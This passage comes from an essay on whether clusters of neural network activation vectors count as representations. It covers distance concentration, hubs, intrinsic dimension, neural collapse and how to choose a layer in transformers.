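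Her example is the state in a frog's brain that makes it flick out its tongue. The state correlates with flies, with frog food and with small dark moving things. A biologist studying how the frog fits into its environment may say that the state represents flies, while one studying the visual mechanism may say that it represents small dark moving things. Egan thinks that nothing in the frog makes one of these the true content. Her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* adds that a state can be accurate or inaccurate only relative to such a gloss. On this view, the question of whether the image classifier's group of pictures represents the tench or the person holding it would have no answer until someone says what they want to explain.

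Egan takes the vehicles to be real, so her view supports the sceptic about groupings less than it may seem to. But some critics doubt that one can be both a realist about vehicles and a pragmatist about content. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, argue that neuroscientists rely on content to identify vehicles. If so, the pragmatic element in content carries over to vehicles. Egan answers a similar objection by saying that researchers use content to describe the ability they want to explain, but the explanation itself need not mention content.

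Artificial networks give her view some support, because researchers can record every unit's activation and group the vectors without using labels, as Black and colleagues did with GPT-2. Shea's own procedure depends more on content, because discarding misclassified examples requires knowing what the outputs represent.

Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, objects that the mathematical description may not be fixed either, because the same physical gate can compute OR in one setting and AND in another. Suppose a gate with three voltage levels outputs high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. It computes OR if medium counts as 1, like high, and AND if medium counts as 0, like low. The physical states are the same in both cases, but the groupings differ. *Troubles with mathematical contents* (2022) also argues that Egan's mathematical contents are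 no more determinate than ordinary ones.

The gate does not show that the grouping is up to the analyst, because the rest of the circuit can determine it. If the next component responds to medium as it does to high, then the gate works as an OR gate in that circuit. In a neural network, later layers can determine how to group an earlier layer's activations in the same way.

In *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, Heemskerk (2025) defends a realist view of content along similar lines. He accepts Egan's demand that a change in content must change the system itself, which he takes to mean changing either what the system does in the task or how it does it. He argues that a study of face recognition by Chang and Tsao (2017) meets this demand, because in that case what the brain can distinguish and decode limits what its states can represent. This standard helps with the tench, because new pictures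 can reveal what the network relies on, but it helps less with the frog if flies are its only food, because no response could then separate "fly" from "food".

### A strong claim and a weak one

The sceptical position combines two claims that need different evidence. The weak claim is that a researcher must state a purpose before asking which grouping is best. Hennig argues for this, and the disagreement between Relative Margin and Weakest Link illustrates it. The strong claim is that, even given a purpose, no fact about the network makes one grouping better than another. Neither Kleinberg's theorem nor the existence of many metrics establishes the strong claim.

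A researcher could test the strong claim for one purpose, predicting how the rest of the network will process an activation vector. They would group the same vectors with several algorithms and metrics, keeping the number of groups equal because smaller groups usually make prediction easier. Then, using inputs that played no part in forming the groups, they would replace vectors with others from the same group and measure how much the output changes. If one grouping did clearly better than the others, and kept its lead in networks trained from different starting weights, the strong claim would be false for those networks and that purpose. Getting the same groups each time would not be enough, because an algorithm can impose similar groups on data that have no gaps.

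The strong claim would gain support if groupings that cut across one another did equally well at the same task. Nested groupings would not count, since they differ only in detail, and neither would groupings that succeed at different tasks. In the example with dogs and beaches, the grouping that separates dogs from everything else predicts the activation of a later unit that responds to dogs, and the one that separates beaches does not. If another unit responds to beaches, the network uses both distinctions, and a pluralist can accept both groupings without conceding that the choice is arbitrary.

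A network's later layers might also respond gradually throughout the space, in which case every grouping would predict poorly compared with a vector's exact position. There would still be facts about how such a network works, but the researcher would choose the borders between its groups, and it would have no representation types of the kind that Shea's radical version requires. Hennig describes a similar dispute about social classes, which may be a convenient way to describe inequality even where society has no sharp divisions.

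## Whether distance still separates groups in wide layers

Clustering by distance works only if some distances are clearly shorter than others. In a layer with thousands of units, most distances between activation vectors can be almost equal, even when the vectors come from two distinct groups. The groups may still be easy to find, but often only by combining many vectors, because comparing vectors in pairs reveals very little.

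### Why distances even out

Suppose that two activation vectors, x and y, are independent draws from a standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions. Each unit's value then has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and does not depend on the other units. Real layers are less simple, but this case is easy to calculate. For each unit, the difference xᵢ − yᵢ has a variance of 2, so its square has a mean of 2 and a variance of 8. The squared distance D² is the sum of d such squares, which gives it a mean of 2d and a variance of 8d. The typical distance is therefore about √(2d). Since a small change in D changes D² by 2D times as much, the standard deviation of D is about

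√(8d) / (2√(2d)) = 1

As units are added, the mean distance between pairs grows but the spread stays near 1. For d = 2, the exact mean is 1.77 and the spread is 0.93, about half the mean. For d = 4,096, a common width in language models, the mean is 90.5 and the spread is 1.0, about 1% of the mean. At that width, nearly all pairs are between 87 and 94 apart.

Now suppose the vectors form two equal groups whose centres are 6 units apart. The mean squared distance between vectors from different groups is then 6² = 36 higher than between vectors from the same group. The last column of the table gives the chance that a random pair from different groups is farther apart than a random pair from the same group.

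| Dimensions | Mean distance within a group | Spread | Mean distance between groups | Chance that the mixed pair is farther apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.77 | 0.93 | 6.17 | 99% |
| 20 | 6.25 | 0.99 | 8.6 | 94% |
| 4,096 | 90.5 | 1.0 | 90.7 | 56% |

At 4,096 dimensions, a single distance is hardly better than chance at showing whether two vectors belong to the same group. A vector's nearest neighbour is a slightly better guide because it is the closest of many vectors. With 10,000 vectors, the nearest neighbour comes from the same group about 70% of the time. Single linkage and HDBSCAN build their trees from short distances, so the other 30% would make them connect the two groups almost immediately.

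### Finding the separating axis

Along the line through the two centres, the groups are as distinct as they were in two dimensions. Positions on this line average −3 for one group and 3 for the other, with a spread of 1 in each. Halfway between the centres, the density of vectors is about 2% of its peak value. Someone who knew the line could sort 99.9% of the vectors correctly. Distances between vectors obscure the groups because they also include the noise from 4,095 other directions.

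A researcher can estimate this line from many vectors with principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most. If the centres are μ and −μ, the variance along the line is 1 + ‖μ‖², which is 10 here, while the variance in every other direction is 1. With unlimited data, the first principal component would be the line itself. In a sample of n vectors, chance makes some directions look more variable than they are. Even if there were no groups, the largest variance in the sample would be about (1 + √(d/n))². Random matrix theory, which studies large tables of random numbers, shows that the first component begins to align with the separating line when

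n > d / ‖μ‖⁴ = 4,096 / 81 ≈ 51

At this threshold the component only starts to contain information about the groups. For large d and n, the cosine of the angle between the component and the true line is given by

cos² = (1 − d / (n‖μ‖⁴)) / (1 + d / (n‖μ‖²))

The table shows how the estimate improves. Its last column is the share of new vectors that fall on the correct side when sorted along the estimated line.

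| Vectors in the sample | Largest variance without groups | Largest variance with two groups | Cosine with the true line | New vectors sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54.8 | 55.5 | 0.30 | 81% |
| 500 | 14.9 | 19.1 | 0.69 | 98% |
| 5,000 | 3.6 | 10.9 | 0.95 | 99.8% |

With 100 vectors, the two variances are too similar for a researcher to be confident that groups exist. With 500, the line sorts nearly all new vectors correctly, even though the sample has far fewer vectors than the layer has units.

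The threshold of 51 assumes two groups of equal size, independent vectors, and noise that is equally strong in every direction. Unequal groups are harder to detect, which matters for networks that represent many rare things. If one group contains a share p of the vectors, the groups add a variance of 36p(1 − p) along the line, which replaces ‖μ‖² in the formulas. The threshold rises to about 390 for a group that contains 10% of the vectors, and to about 32,000 vectors for a group that contains 1%, of which only about 320 belong to the group.

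The threshold also rises with the number of groups. If k equal groups are all 6 units apart, they add a variance of only 18/k along each of k − 1 directions. The threshold is then about 1,260 vectors for ten groups and 126,000 for a hundred.

Correlated noise can keep the first principal component from separating the groups. If the brightness of a picture affects many units at once and has a variance of 50, the first component will follow brightness, and the groups will appear on a later component or be lost among many others. Vectors from neighbouring tokens in one text are not independent either, so 500 of them may provide less information than 500 vectors from separate texts.

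Finally, a component with a large variance does not have to contain groups. A single elongated cloud with a variance of 10 along one line would produce the same first component as the two groups. To check for a gap, the researcher has to look at how vectors are distributed along the component, preferably with vectors that were not used to estimate it.

### When distances concentrate

Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved that distances even out under much broader conditions than those of the Gaussian example. Their theorem concerns a fixed number of data points and a query point drawn independently of them. Let D be the distance from the query to a random data point. If, for some positive number p,

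Var(Dᵖ) / (E[Dᵖ])² → 0 as d increases

then the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest approaches 1. More exactly, for every ε > 0, the probability that the farthest distance is at most 1 + ε times the nearest tends to 1. The Gaussian example meets the condition with p = 2, because 8d / (2d)² = 2/d. Researchers call this effect the concentration of distances.

The theorem describes a limit, but the effect appears well before 4,096 dimensions. Beyer and colleagues simulated a million points with independent, uniform coordinates. In one dimension, the farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest, but in 20 dimensions it was only four times as far. *Lower Bounds on Performance of Metric Tree Indexing Schemes* (2008) reports a median distance of 1.97 from a query to its nearest neighbour among 10,000 random points in a 50-dimensional cube, where the average distance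 between points was 2.87.

Distances can concentrate even when coordinates are correlated. In one simulation by Beyer and colleagues, each coordinate included half of the previous one, and the distances still behaved almost as if the coordinates were independent. But points on a two-dimensional plane behaved like two-dimensional data, no matter how many coordinates described them.

Clustered data can also avoid the problem, provided that the query falls inside a cluster. The query is then much closer to that cluster than to the others, although which member of the cluster is nearest means little. If the query falls outside every cluster, even the choice of nearest cluster may be meaningless. This affects Shea's argument from new inputs, which requires the new inputs to fall inside clusters formed by the training examples. A k-means assignment cannot show that they do, because it assigns every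 new vector to the nearest mean, however far away it is.

Durrant and Kabán (2009), in *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful*, proved the converse, that distances do not concentrate if the ratio in the theorem does not shrink to zero and there are enough data points for the average of Dᵖ to lie between its smallest and largest values. They applied this result to data in which each coordinate is a weighted sum of a few shared factors plus independent noise. For distances to stay spread out in such data, the total contribution of the shared factors must grow at least in proportion to the number of coordinates.

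Two groups at a fixed distance of 6 do not meet this requirement. They become harder to separate as the layer widens, because the extra units add noise without moving the groups apart. But if every unit's mean shifts by half a standard deviation, in opposite directions for the two groups, the distance between the centres grows with the width of the layer. In a layer of two units, the centres are 1.4 apart and the groups overlap heavily. In a layer of 4,096 units, the centres are 64 apart. The mean distance between vectors is then 110.9 for different groups and 90.5 for the same group, with a spread of about 1 in each case, so the distance between two vectors is enough to tell whether they belong to the same group. Wider layers therefore make groups easier to separate if the added units respond to the difference between them.

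### Hubs

In high dimensions, a few points also tend to become near neighbours of very many others. In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) call these points hubs. They define Nₖ(x) as the number of other points that have x among their k nearest neighbours. Its average is always k, but its distribution can be very uneven.

Hubs arise because some points are slightly closer to the centre of the data than others. In the Gaussian example with one group, vectors have a typical length of √d, which is 64 for d = 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. A vector two standard deviations shorter than average has a length of 62.6. Its mean squared distance to the other vectors is 62.6² + 4,096, so it is typically 89.5 from them, compared with 90.5 for a vector of average length. This difference of 1.0 is five times the 0.2 that belonging to different groups added in the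 earlier example. A slightly shorter vector can therefore become a near neighbour of many vectors in both groups.

Radovanović and colleagues used skewness to measure how uneven Nₖ is. Skewness is zero for a symmetric distribution and rises when a few points have very high counts. For 10,000 Gaussian points and k = 5, it was 0.12 in 3 dimensions, 2.06 in 20 and 19.2 in 100. Cosine distance did not produce hubs in this example because it ignores the lengths of vectors, but the researchers do not expect it to avoid hubs in most real data.

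Hubs make clusters less distinct because they are close to points in other clusters. Points far from the centre do too, because they are far even from members of their own cluster. Radovanović and colleagues found that in real data with several groups, hubs tend to lie near the centres of their own groups rather than near the centre of the whole dataset.

Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, looked for hubs in five language models. They took 50,000 passages of 20 words from each of three text collections and recorded the last layer's activation vector for the final token of each passage. They counted a passage as a hub if it was among the ten nearest neighbours of at least 100 others. The table gives the number of hubs in one collection, Pile10k, before and after rescaling every vector to length 1.

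| Model | Hubs with Euclidean distance | Hubs after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 404 | 156 |
| Mistral | 292 | 201 |
| Opt | 181 | 180 |
| Llama | 85 | 34 |
| Olmo | 41 | 41 |

The neighbours of these hubs were mostly passages with unrelated meanings, so grouping passages by nearness could put unrelated ones together. Rescaling removed more than half of the hubs in Pythia and Llama but made almost no difference in Opt and Olmo, so differences in vector length explain only some of them. Width alone does not explain the hubs either, because Pythia had none in this collection after 512 training steps and 484 after 64,000, while its width stayed the same.

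The model predicts the next token by taking the dot product of the passage's vector with a vector for each token in its vocabulary and converting the results into probabilities, not by comparing passages with each other. Nielsen and colleagues treated 1 minus a token's probability as its distance from the passage, and proved that these distances concentrate only if the model gives all tokens nearly equal probabilities. This measure also produced hubs, but they were common tokens such as "the" and the comma, which are often good guesses. When Pythia's top prediction on Pile10k was a hub, it was right 39% of the time, compared with 28% for other tokens. Euclidean distances between passages can therefore mislead researchers without impairing the model.

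### Intrinsic dimension

The number of units in a layer is often a poor guide to how strongly distances concentrate, because activation vectors may fill only a small part of activation space. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent coordinates needed to locate a point within a small region of the data. Activations that lie on a curved sheet have an intrinsic dimension of 2, even in a layer of 4,096 units.

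Researchers can estimate it from the distances between neighbours. If points are spread evenly in m dimensions, the number of points within a radius r of a given point grows in proportion to rᵐ. Doubling the radius takes in four times as many points in two dimensions, but about a million times as many in 20. In high dimensions, most of a point's neighbours are therefore at nearly the same distance from it. The maximum likelihood estimator, which Radovanović and colleagues used, turns this into a formula. If T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ are the distances from one point to its k nearest neighbours, in increasing order, the estimate at that point is

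m = (k − 1) / [ln(Tₖ/T₁) + ln(Tₖ/T₂) + … + ln(Tₖ/Tₖ₋₁)]

Three neighbours at distances 0.5, 0.8 and 1 give an estimated intrinsic dimension of 2.2, while neighbours at 0.95, 0.98 and 1 give 28. Three neighbours are too few for a reliable estimate, so researchers use more and average the results over many points.

Radovanović and colleagues applied the estimator to 50 datasets, none of which consisted of network activations. The estimated intrinsic dimension was 13.7 for a dataset with 617 measurements per example and 55 for film reviews with 11,885 word counts each, but 3,226 for newsgroup posts with 7,827 word counts each. Across all the datasets, the skewness of Nₖ correlated at 0.80 with intrinsic dimension and at 0.62 with the number of measurements. The team also shuffled each measurement separately across examples, which removes the relations between measurements and raises the intrinsic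 dimension. In the dataset with 617 measurements, this raised the skewness from 1.1 to 6.5.

*Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) notes that many real high-dimensional datasets have low intrinsic dimensions, which greatly reduces the concentration of distances, and that nearest-neighbour classifiers still achieve reasonable accuracy. *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (2012) reports that distances concentrate more slowly when dimensions depend on one another. Activation vectors also often have an intrinsic dimension far below the width of their layer, though it varies with depth. If the vectors in the two-group example varied along only 20 dimensions, the row for 20 in the first table would apply however many units the layer had, and a single distance would be quite informative.

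An estimate of intrinsic dimension is not enough to determine whether a layer has groups. Noise in every unit adds dimensions, even if only one direction separates the groups. The estimate also depends on the scale, since noise may dominate the distances to the closest neighbours but hardly affect larger distances. Small samples tend to give estimates that are too low when the true dimension is high. Durrant and Kabán showed that distances need not concentrate in data with many underlying factors, as long as the factors create enough correlation between the measurements.

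Low-dimensional activity also has a disadvantage for a network. According to Ostojic and Fusi (2023), in *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, high-dimensional activity lets a linear readout separate the same inputs in many different ways, but the results generalise poorly to new situations. One-dimensional activity generalises well, but only for the distinction it represents. Between these extremes, activity can vary along a separate direction for each of several properties. It then preserves information about all of them and still generalises well.

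### A few very large coordinates

Concentration can also be weak merely because a few units have far larger values than the rest, as is often the case in language models. Such units can dominate every distance in the layer. If one unit in a layer of 4,096 has a standard deviation of 100 and each of the others has a standard deviation of 1, the large unit contributes 10,000 / (10,000 + 4,095), or 71%, of the average squared distance. Ranking pairs by distance then mostly ranks them by their difference on that one unit.

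For independent Gaussian units with variances λ₁, λ₂, …, the distances have the same relative spread as in a layer with

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

equally variable units. This number is 4,096 when all the variances are equal, but only about 2 with the large unit. The distances are therefore well spread out but depend mainly on one unit, which may be unrelated to the groups the researcher wants to find. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) argues more generally that concentration cannot show whether distances are meaningful. It proposes judging distances by how informative they are about the true structure underneath the noise, and notes that neighbours can still be correct when noise dominates the distances.

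Cosine similarity has a related problem with units that have a large average value. Suppose one unit is always 200 and the other 4,095 are independent standard Gaussians. Two random vectors then have a cosine similarity of about 40,000 / 44,095 = 0.91, compared with near 0 without the large unit, even though that unit contains no information about the input. Euclidean distance is unaffected because the constant cancels out.

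Standardising corrects both problems by subtracting each unit's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so every unit contributes equally to the average squared distance. Bäuerle and colleagues do not subtract the mean because they interpret zero as the absence of a feature. They instead divide by the largest absolute value, which preserves zero but is sensitive to rare extremes. If a unit normally stays below 10 but reaches 1,000 for one input, dividing by the maximum shrinks its ordinary values to less than 0.01.

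Standardising can also remove groups. If the large unit is −100 for half the inputs and 100 for the other half, the two groups are easy to see in the original distances. After standardising, the two values are −1 and 1, and the gap of 2 changes a typical distance of 90.5 by only about 0.02. A nearly constant unit that varies only through small random errors now counts as much as any other. Whether to keep the large unit's influence depends on how much the next layer responds to it, which a researcher can check from the weights or by changing the unit's value.

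Another remedy is to project the vectors onto their first few principal components. If 20 components include the line between the groups and the noise is equal in every direction, this brings the two-group example close to the 20-dimensional row in the first table. But the large unit would take up the first component unless the researcher standardised the units beforehand. Projection also removes the separation between groups when the line between them has little variance. For example, two groups may have centres 1 unit apart and a spread of 0.1 along the line between them. They are ten standard deviations apart, but the total variance along the line is 0.26. If every other direction has a variance of 1, this line is the last principal component, and a researcher who keeps the first 20 will not be able to tell the groups apart.

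## Whether the groups depend on the layer

A deep network gives each input a different activation vector at every layer, so researchers must choose a layer before clustering. In one image classifier, the same photographs form two groups by brightness at the input, a single group about a quarter of the way through, and roughly one group per class near the output. With language models, researchers must also choose which tokens' vectors to use, because each layer produces a vector for every token.

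### Intrinsic dimension across layers

*Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (Ansuini, Laio and colleagues, 2019) estimated intrinsic dimension at different depths of 14 image classifiers. It used a version of the maximum likelihood estimator that uses only the distances from each vector to its two nearest neighbours. The closer the ratio of those two distances is to 1, the higher the estimate.

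In most of the networks the estimate rose in the early layers and then fell, a shape the team call a hunchback. It peaked at 100 to 120, between 20% and 40% of the way through the network. In the last hidden layer, which had 512 to 4,096 units, it was only about 12 to 25. Networks with lower estimates in that layer classified new images better. Untrained networks did not show the hunchback.

Schulte and Rügamer (2026) argue in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that the rise cannot be in the true dimension. Nearly all standard layers are Lipschitz, meaning they never increase the distance between two vectors by more than a fixed factor. Such a layer can flatten a solid into a sheet but not the reverse, so the true dimension can only fall or stay the same from layer to layer.

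An estimate of dimension can rise anyway, because it depends on scale. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) points out that stretching one coordinate enough makes data look one-dimensional. Suppose 1,000 points lie at random on a strip 10,000 units long and 1 unit wide. Neighbours are about 10 units apart along the strip, so its width hardly affects their distances, and the estimate is close to 1. If the next layer shrinks the strip to a square, the estimate rises to about 2, although the points were on a two-dimensional surface all along.

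Schulte and Rügamer found a related effect in three language models. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, so their ratios moved towards 1 and the dimension estimates rose. The estimates also rose and fell with the entropy of the activations, which is higher when the variance is spread over more directions. Even if the estimates are not true dimensions, they remain informative for clustering because they reflect how similar the distances to near and far neighbours have become.

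### When density peaks match classes

In *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020), Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues followed groups through ResNet152, a classifier with 152 layers. They used 300 photographs from each of 300 classes in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. At each layer they looked for density peaks, which are points with more data around them than their neighbours have. Every other point joins the group of its nearest denser neighbour, and two groups merge if the dip in density between them could be due to chance.

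| Layer | Main density peaks |
|---|---|
| Input | Two: light images and dark images |
| 34 | One |
| 97 to 142 | Two: mostly animals and mostly artefacts |
| 145 | Smaller peaks appear, for example for some insects, dogs and cars |
| 148 | Many, for single classes or for similar classes such as birds or ships |
| 152 | About one per class |

At layer 142, the two largest peaks still contained 97% of the images. The team compared the peaks with the 300 classes using the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 when two groupings match only by chance and 1 when they match perfectly. The index was near 0 at layer 142 and reached 0.55 by the end of the network. Over the same few layers, the share of an image's 30 nearest neighbours in its own class rose from 10% to 72%. Similar classifiers also showed a late jump. A network trained on handwritten digits did not, because 78% of neighbours already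 shared a class at the input.

The vectors for beagles and pugs must already differ at layer 142 in ways that the later layers can use, because those layers receive only the output of layer 142. Someone who clustered only layer 142 could miss this difference, since the information can be present without a density peak.

The images in this experiment came from the network's training set. Lee and Vijayan (2024) tested new images in *Searching for Internal Symbols Underlying Deep Learning*. They clustered activation vectors at four depths of a smaller network, ResNet18, and used the clusters to predict which of 78 classes an object belonged to. With 1,000 clusters at each depth, the predictions were right 22%, 27%, 47% and about 80% of the time, from the earliest layer to the latest. Random guessing would be right 1.3% of the time.

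### Neural collapse

The strongest evidence for clusters comes from the last layer before a classifier's decision. Modern classifiers often continue training after they have stopped making mistakes on the training images, because the loss can still fall as the network becomes more confident. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 models, using seven image datasets and three types of network, and measured the last-layer vectors during this phase. They observed four trends, which they call neural collapse:

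- The vectors of each class converge on their class mean, so the variation within classes approaches zero.
- The class means become equally long, measured from the overall mean, and equally far apart.
- The weights of each output unit line up with the mean of its class.
- The network's answer becomes the class whose mean is nearest by Euclidean distance.

With C classes, the cosine between any two class means, measured from the overall mean, approaches −1/(C − 1). This is −0.5 for three classes, an angle of 120 degrees, and −0.11 for ten, or about 96 degrees.

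Full collapse would meet nearly all the requirements of Shea's account. There are real gaps between groups, and the network's decision follows the same rule that k-means uses to assign a point to a group, which is to choose the nearest mean. Distance therefore matters to the network's decision as well as to a researcher's description of the layer.

Collapse also removes the differences between members of a class. A dog on a beach and a dog in a kitchen end up with the same vector, and no method could recover the beach from it. The even spacing removes similarities between classes as well, because dogs are then as far from wolves as from teapots. This is a problem for Churchland's view that content depends on the arrangement of the prototypes, since any two fully collapsed networks with the same number of classes have the same arrangement, whatever their classes are. Real networks may not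 collapse fully. Doimo and colleagues found that animals and artefacts still occupied different parts of the final layer of ResNet152.

Papyan and colleagues measured collapse on training images and reported that accuracy on new images improved as collapse progressed. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that the vectors of new images do not collapse in the same way, and that in several settings more collapse on the training images coincided with worse performance on new images or new tasks. Shea's argument for content relies on new inputs falling into old clusters, so collapse on the training set alone gives it limited support. Later research, summarised in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), has linked collapse to network size, the loss function and the way training adjusts the weights.

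Language models cannot collapse fully in this sense. A layer with 4,096 units can represent at most 4,097 equally spaced points, while a vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens. The training error also never reaches zero on ordinary text, because the same words can continue in several ways.

### The residual stream

Most language models are transformers, which build up each token's vector by addition. If hₗ is the vector after layer l, the next layer computes

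hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + aₗ + mₗ

where aₗ is what the attention step adds, using information from other tokens, and mₗ is what a further step adds by processing each token separately. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. It starts as a learned vector for the token itself, so the first groups tend to follow word form. At the end, the model compares the vector with one vector for each token in the vocabulary to predict the next token, so the last groups tend to follow the predicted word. In between, the additions can contain information about grammar or topic.

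Groups can change even if the model keeps all the earlier information. In the following example, the first coordinate depends on the word and the second on the topic of the surrounding text.

| Token | Early layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|
| "bank" in a text about rivers | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| "bank" in a text about loans | (2, 0) | (2, 5) |
| "branch" in a text about rivers | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
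| "branch" in a text about loans | (0, 0) | (0, 5) |

For k = 2, k-means groups the tokens by word in the early layer and by topic in the later one. The first coordinate is the same in both layers, so the next layer can still separate "bank" from "branch" as easily as before. As with the pictures of dogs and beaches, two clusters can capture only one of the two properties, here the one with the larger differences.

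Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, looked for such changes in five 32-layer language models. At every layer they trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property from the activation vector. Probes for a sentence's length and the words it contained did well in the early layers but worse in the middle layers, around the peak in estimated intrinsic dimension. Probes for grammar and meaning reached their best or near-best accuracy at that peak and mostly maintained it in later layers. Information about particular words became easier to read again near the output, probably because the layers there help predict a word.

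In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) searched for density peaks among the vectors. This tests directly whether the vectors form groups, which probes do not show. The researchers gave several models 9,181 multiple-choice questions from 57 school and university subjects. When the prompt included five solved examples, the groups in an early layer of Llama 3 8B matched the subjects closely, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.82. In 75 of the 77 groups in layer 4, more than 80% of the members came from a single subject. After about layer 17, the number of groups fell to between 10 and 20.

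The groups also depended on the prompt and on further training. Without solved examples, the index for subjects stayed below 0.27. When the team instead trained the model further on similar questions, the groups in the late layers matched the letter of the answer more closely. A description of how "layer 4 of Llama" groups questions is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the prompt.

### Layer-by-layer measurements

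Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, compared every layer of several language models on 32 tasks, such as classifying, clustering and ranking texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one, by 2% to 16% on average. The best layer was often near the middle. Skean and colleagues suggest that middle layers have discarded superficial detail but are not yet too specialised for predicting the next token. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reviews similar findings. In multilingual models, for instance, the vectors for different languages became more alike until about three quarters of the way through the layers, and then less alike.

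The middle layer is usually best, but not always. *Improving Topic Modeling by Distilling Soft Labels from Language Models* (2026) used layers of a small model, ERNIE-4.5-0.3B, to sort newsgroup posts into topics. Topic purity, which measures how far each topic contained posts from a single newsgroup, rose slightly with depth, from 0.501 with the middle layer to 0.512 at three quarters of the depth and 0.520 with the final layer. After comparing all layers of 11 models, *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) concluded that it is still uncertain whether information is distributed across depth in the same way in every model.

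The layer at which a model's next-token prediction first appears also depends on the method used to read the layers. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two ways of extracting the predicted token from intermediate vectors. Applying the model's own final step to the vectors recovered almost nothing until the last layers. A method based on each layer's own geometry ranked the right token first, out of roughly 100,000 candidates, about 20% of the time at layer 1.

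Cluster labels can also reflect an assumption about depth. In *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026), the researchers asked a language model to name clusters from example texts and next-token predictions. They told it to treat the predictions as secondary evidence in early layers and to weight them heavily in the last 30% of the network. The paper states that this weighting is part of the prompt, not a measured property of the layers. If the names of clusters in late layers mention next words more often, the instructions may be the reason.

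### Which token to use

In most language models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so its vector cannot depend on the words that follow. In "The bank was muddy", for example, "muddy" has no effect on the vector for "bank". Only the last token's vector can depend on the whole text, which is why Cheng et al. and Doimo et al. used it. But that vector also reflects the last token's own word form, and the model uses it to predict the next token. If a passage breaks off after "the", its last vector may group with those of other passages that end in "the".

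Averaging all of a text's token vectors avoids relying on one position, but it can hide differences between texts. A text with token vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) has the same average as one whose token vectors are both (0, 0). Yu and colleagues clustered every token separately, which gives groups of words in context instead of groups of texts.

This choice may explain some conflicting results. Cheng and colleagues found that information about meaning emerged where the estimated intrinsic dimension was high, whereas Valeriani and colleagues had earlier placed it where the dimension was falling. Cheng and colleagues think the difference may be partly because the earlier team averaged over tokens and used a different kind of probe. Similarly, Schulte and Rügamer found that the average cosine similarity between the last tokens of different texts changed little across Llama's layers. Another team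 had reported an increase, but had compared tokens within the same text, which influence one another.

For a text of 20 tokens and a model with 32 layers, a researcher can use the vector at any of the 20 positions, or the average of all 20, from any layer, which makes 672 possible sets of vectors. If they try many of these sets and report only the one with the clearest groups, the groups may look clearer than they would on new texts.

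### One network or many layers

A defender of clusters can reply that different groups at different layers do not contradict each other. On Shea's account, hidden layers are intermediate steps, and NETtalk's split between vowels and consonants was useful because it differed from the final list of sounds. ResNet152 fits this account, since its two groups for animals and artefacts later broke up into classes, as one would expect if the network narrowed down its answer in stages. Even groups that cut across one another, such as subjects and answer letters, are compatible if they belong to different layers. The defender only has to name the layer, as in "at layer 4, the model groups questions by subject".

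A critic could accept this and still object that researchers usually want to know whether the model as a whole represents something, such as the subject of a question, and the answer could be yes at layer 4 and no at layer 25. Without a rule for choosing or combining layers, researchers could find support for almost any such claim at some layer, and a negative result at any single layer would not refute it.

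The residual stream weakens the reply, because information can pass through it unchanged from one layer to the next. In the example with "bank" and "branch", the first coordinate is the same in the early layer and the later one. It would be odd to count it as a new vehicle at each layer, and odder still to say that the vehicle disappears when larger differences in topic change the clusters. A defender could follow the groups from layer to layer instead, as *Cluster Paths* does, but would still have to decide which layers to include.

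### Rules for choosing a layer

One possible rule is to choose the layer from which a probe best decodes the property in question. This is practical and explains why many researchers now use middle layers for text. But no layer can contain more information about the input than the input itself, so the probe's performance shows how easily that kind of probe can read the property. The best layer can be at a very different depth for another method of reading, as the two methods of extracting the next token show. The rule also cannot decide between layers that do equally well, as many did for grammar and meaning in Cheng and colleagues' models.

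A probe can also reach high accuracy by detecting something other than the intended property. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes to detect an emotion and its components at each layer of several models. A few components were sometimes easiest to detect in very early layers, but those probes did poorly when applied to later layers. They may have relied on superficial cues such as sentence length. Testing probes on other layers would catch some of these cases, but a probe for a real property could also fail this test if the model encoded the property differently at each layer.

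A second candidate is the layer where the groups have the greatest causal effect on the output. This at least ties the choice to what the network does. *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* illustrates that clear groups at a layer do not guarantee that the network still processes them correctly. The study removed units from the first layer of a small network that classified Japanese characters. The network made more mistakes, especially on one character, but the classes remained about as well separated in the hidden layers as before. The researchers measured separation on two-dimensional maps of the activations, and such maps can distort distances.

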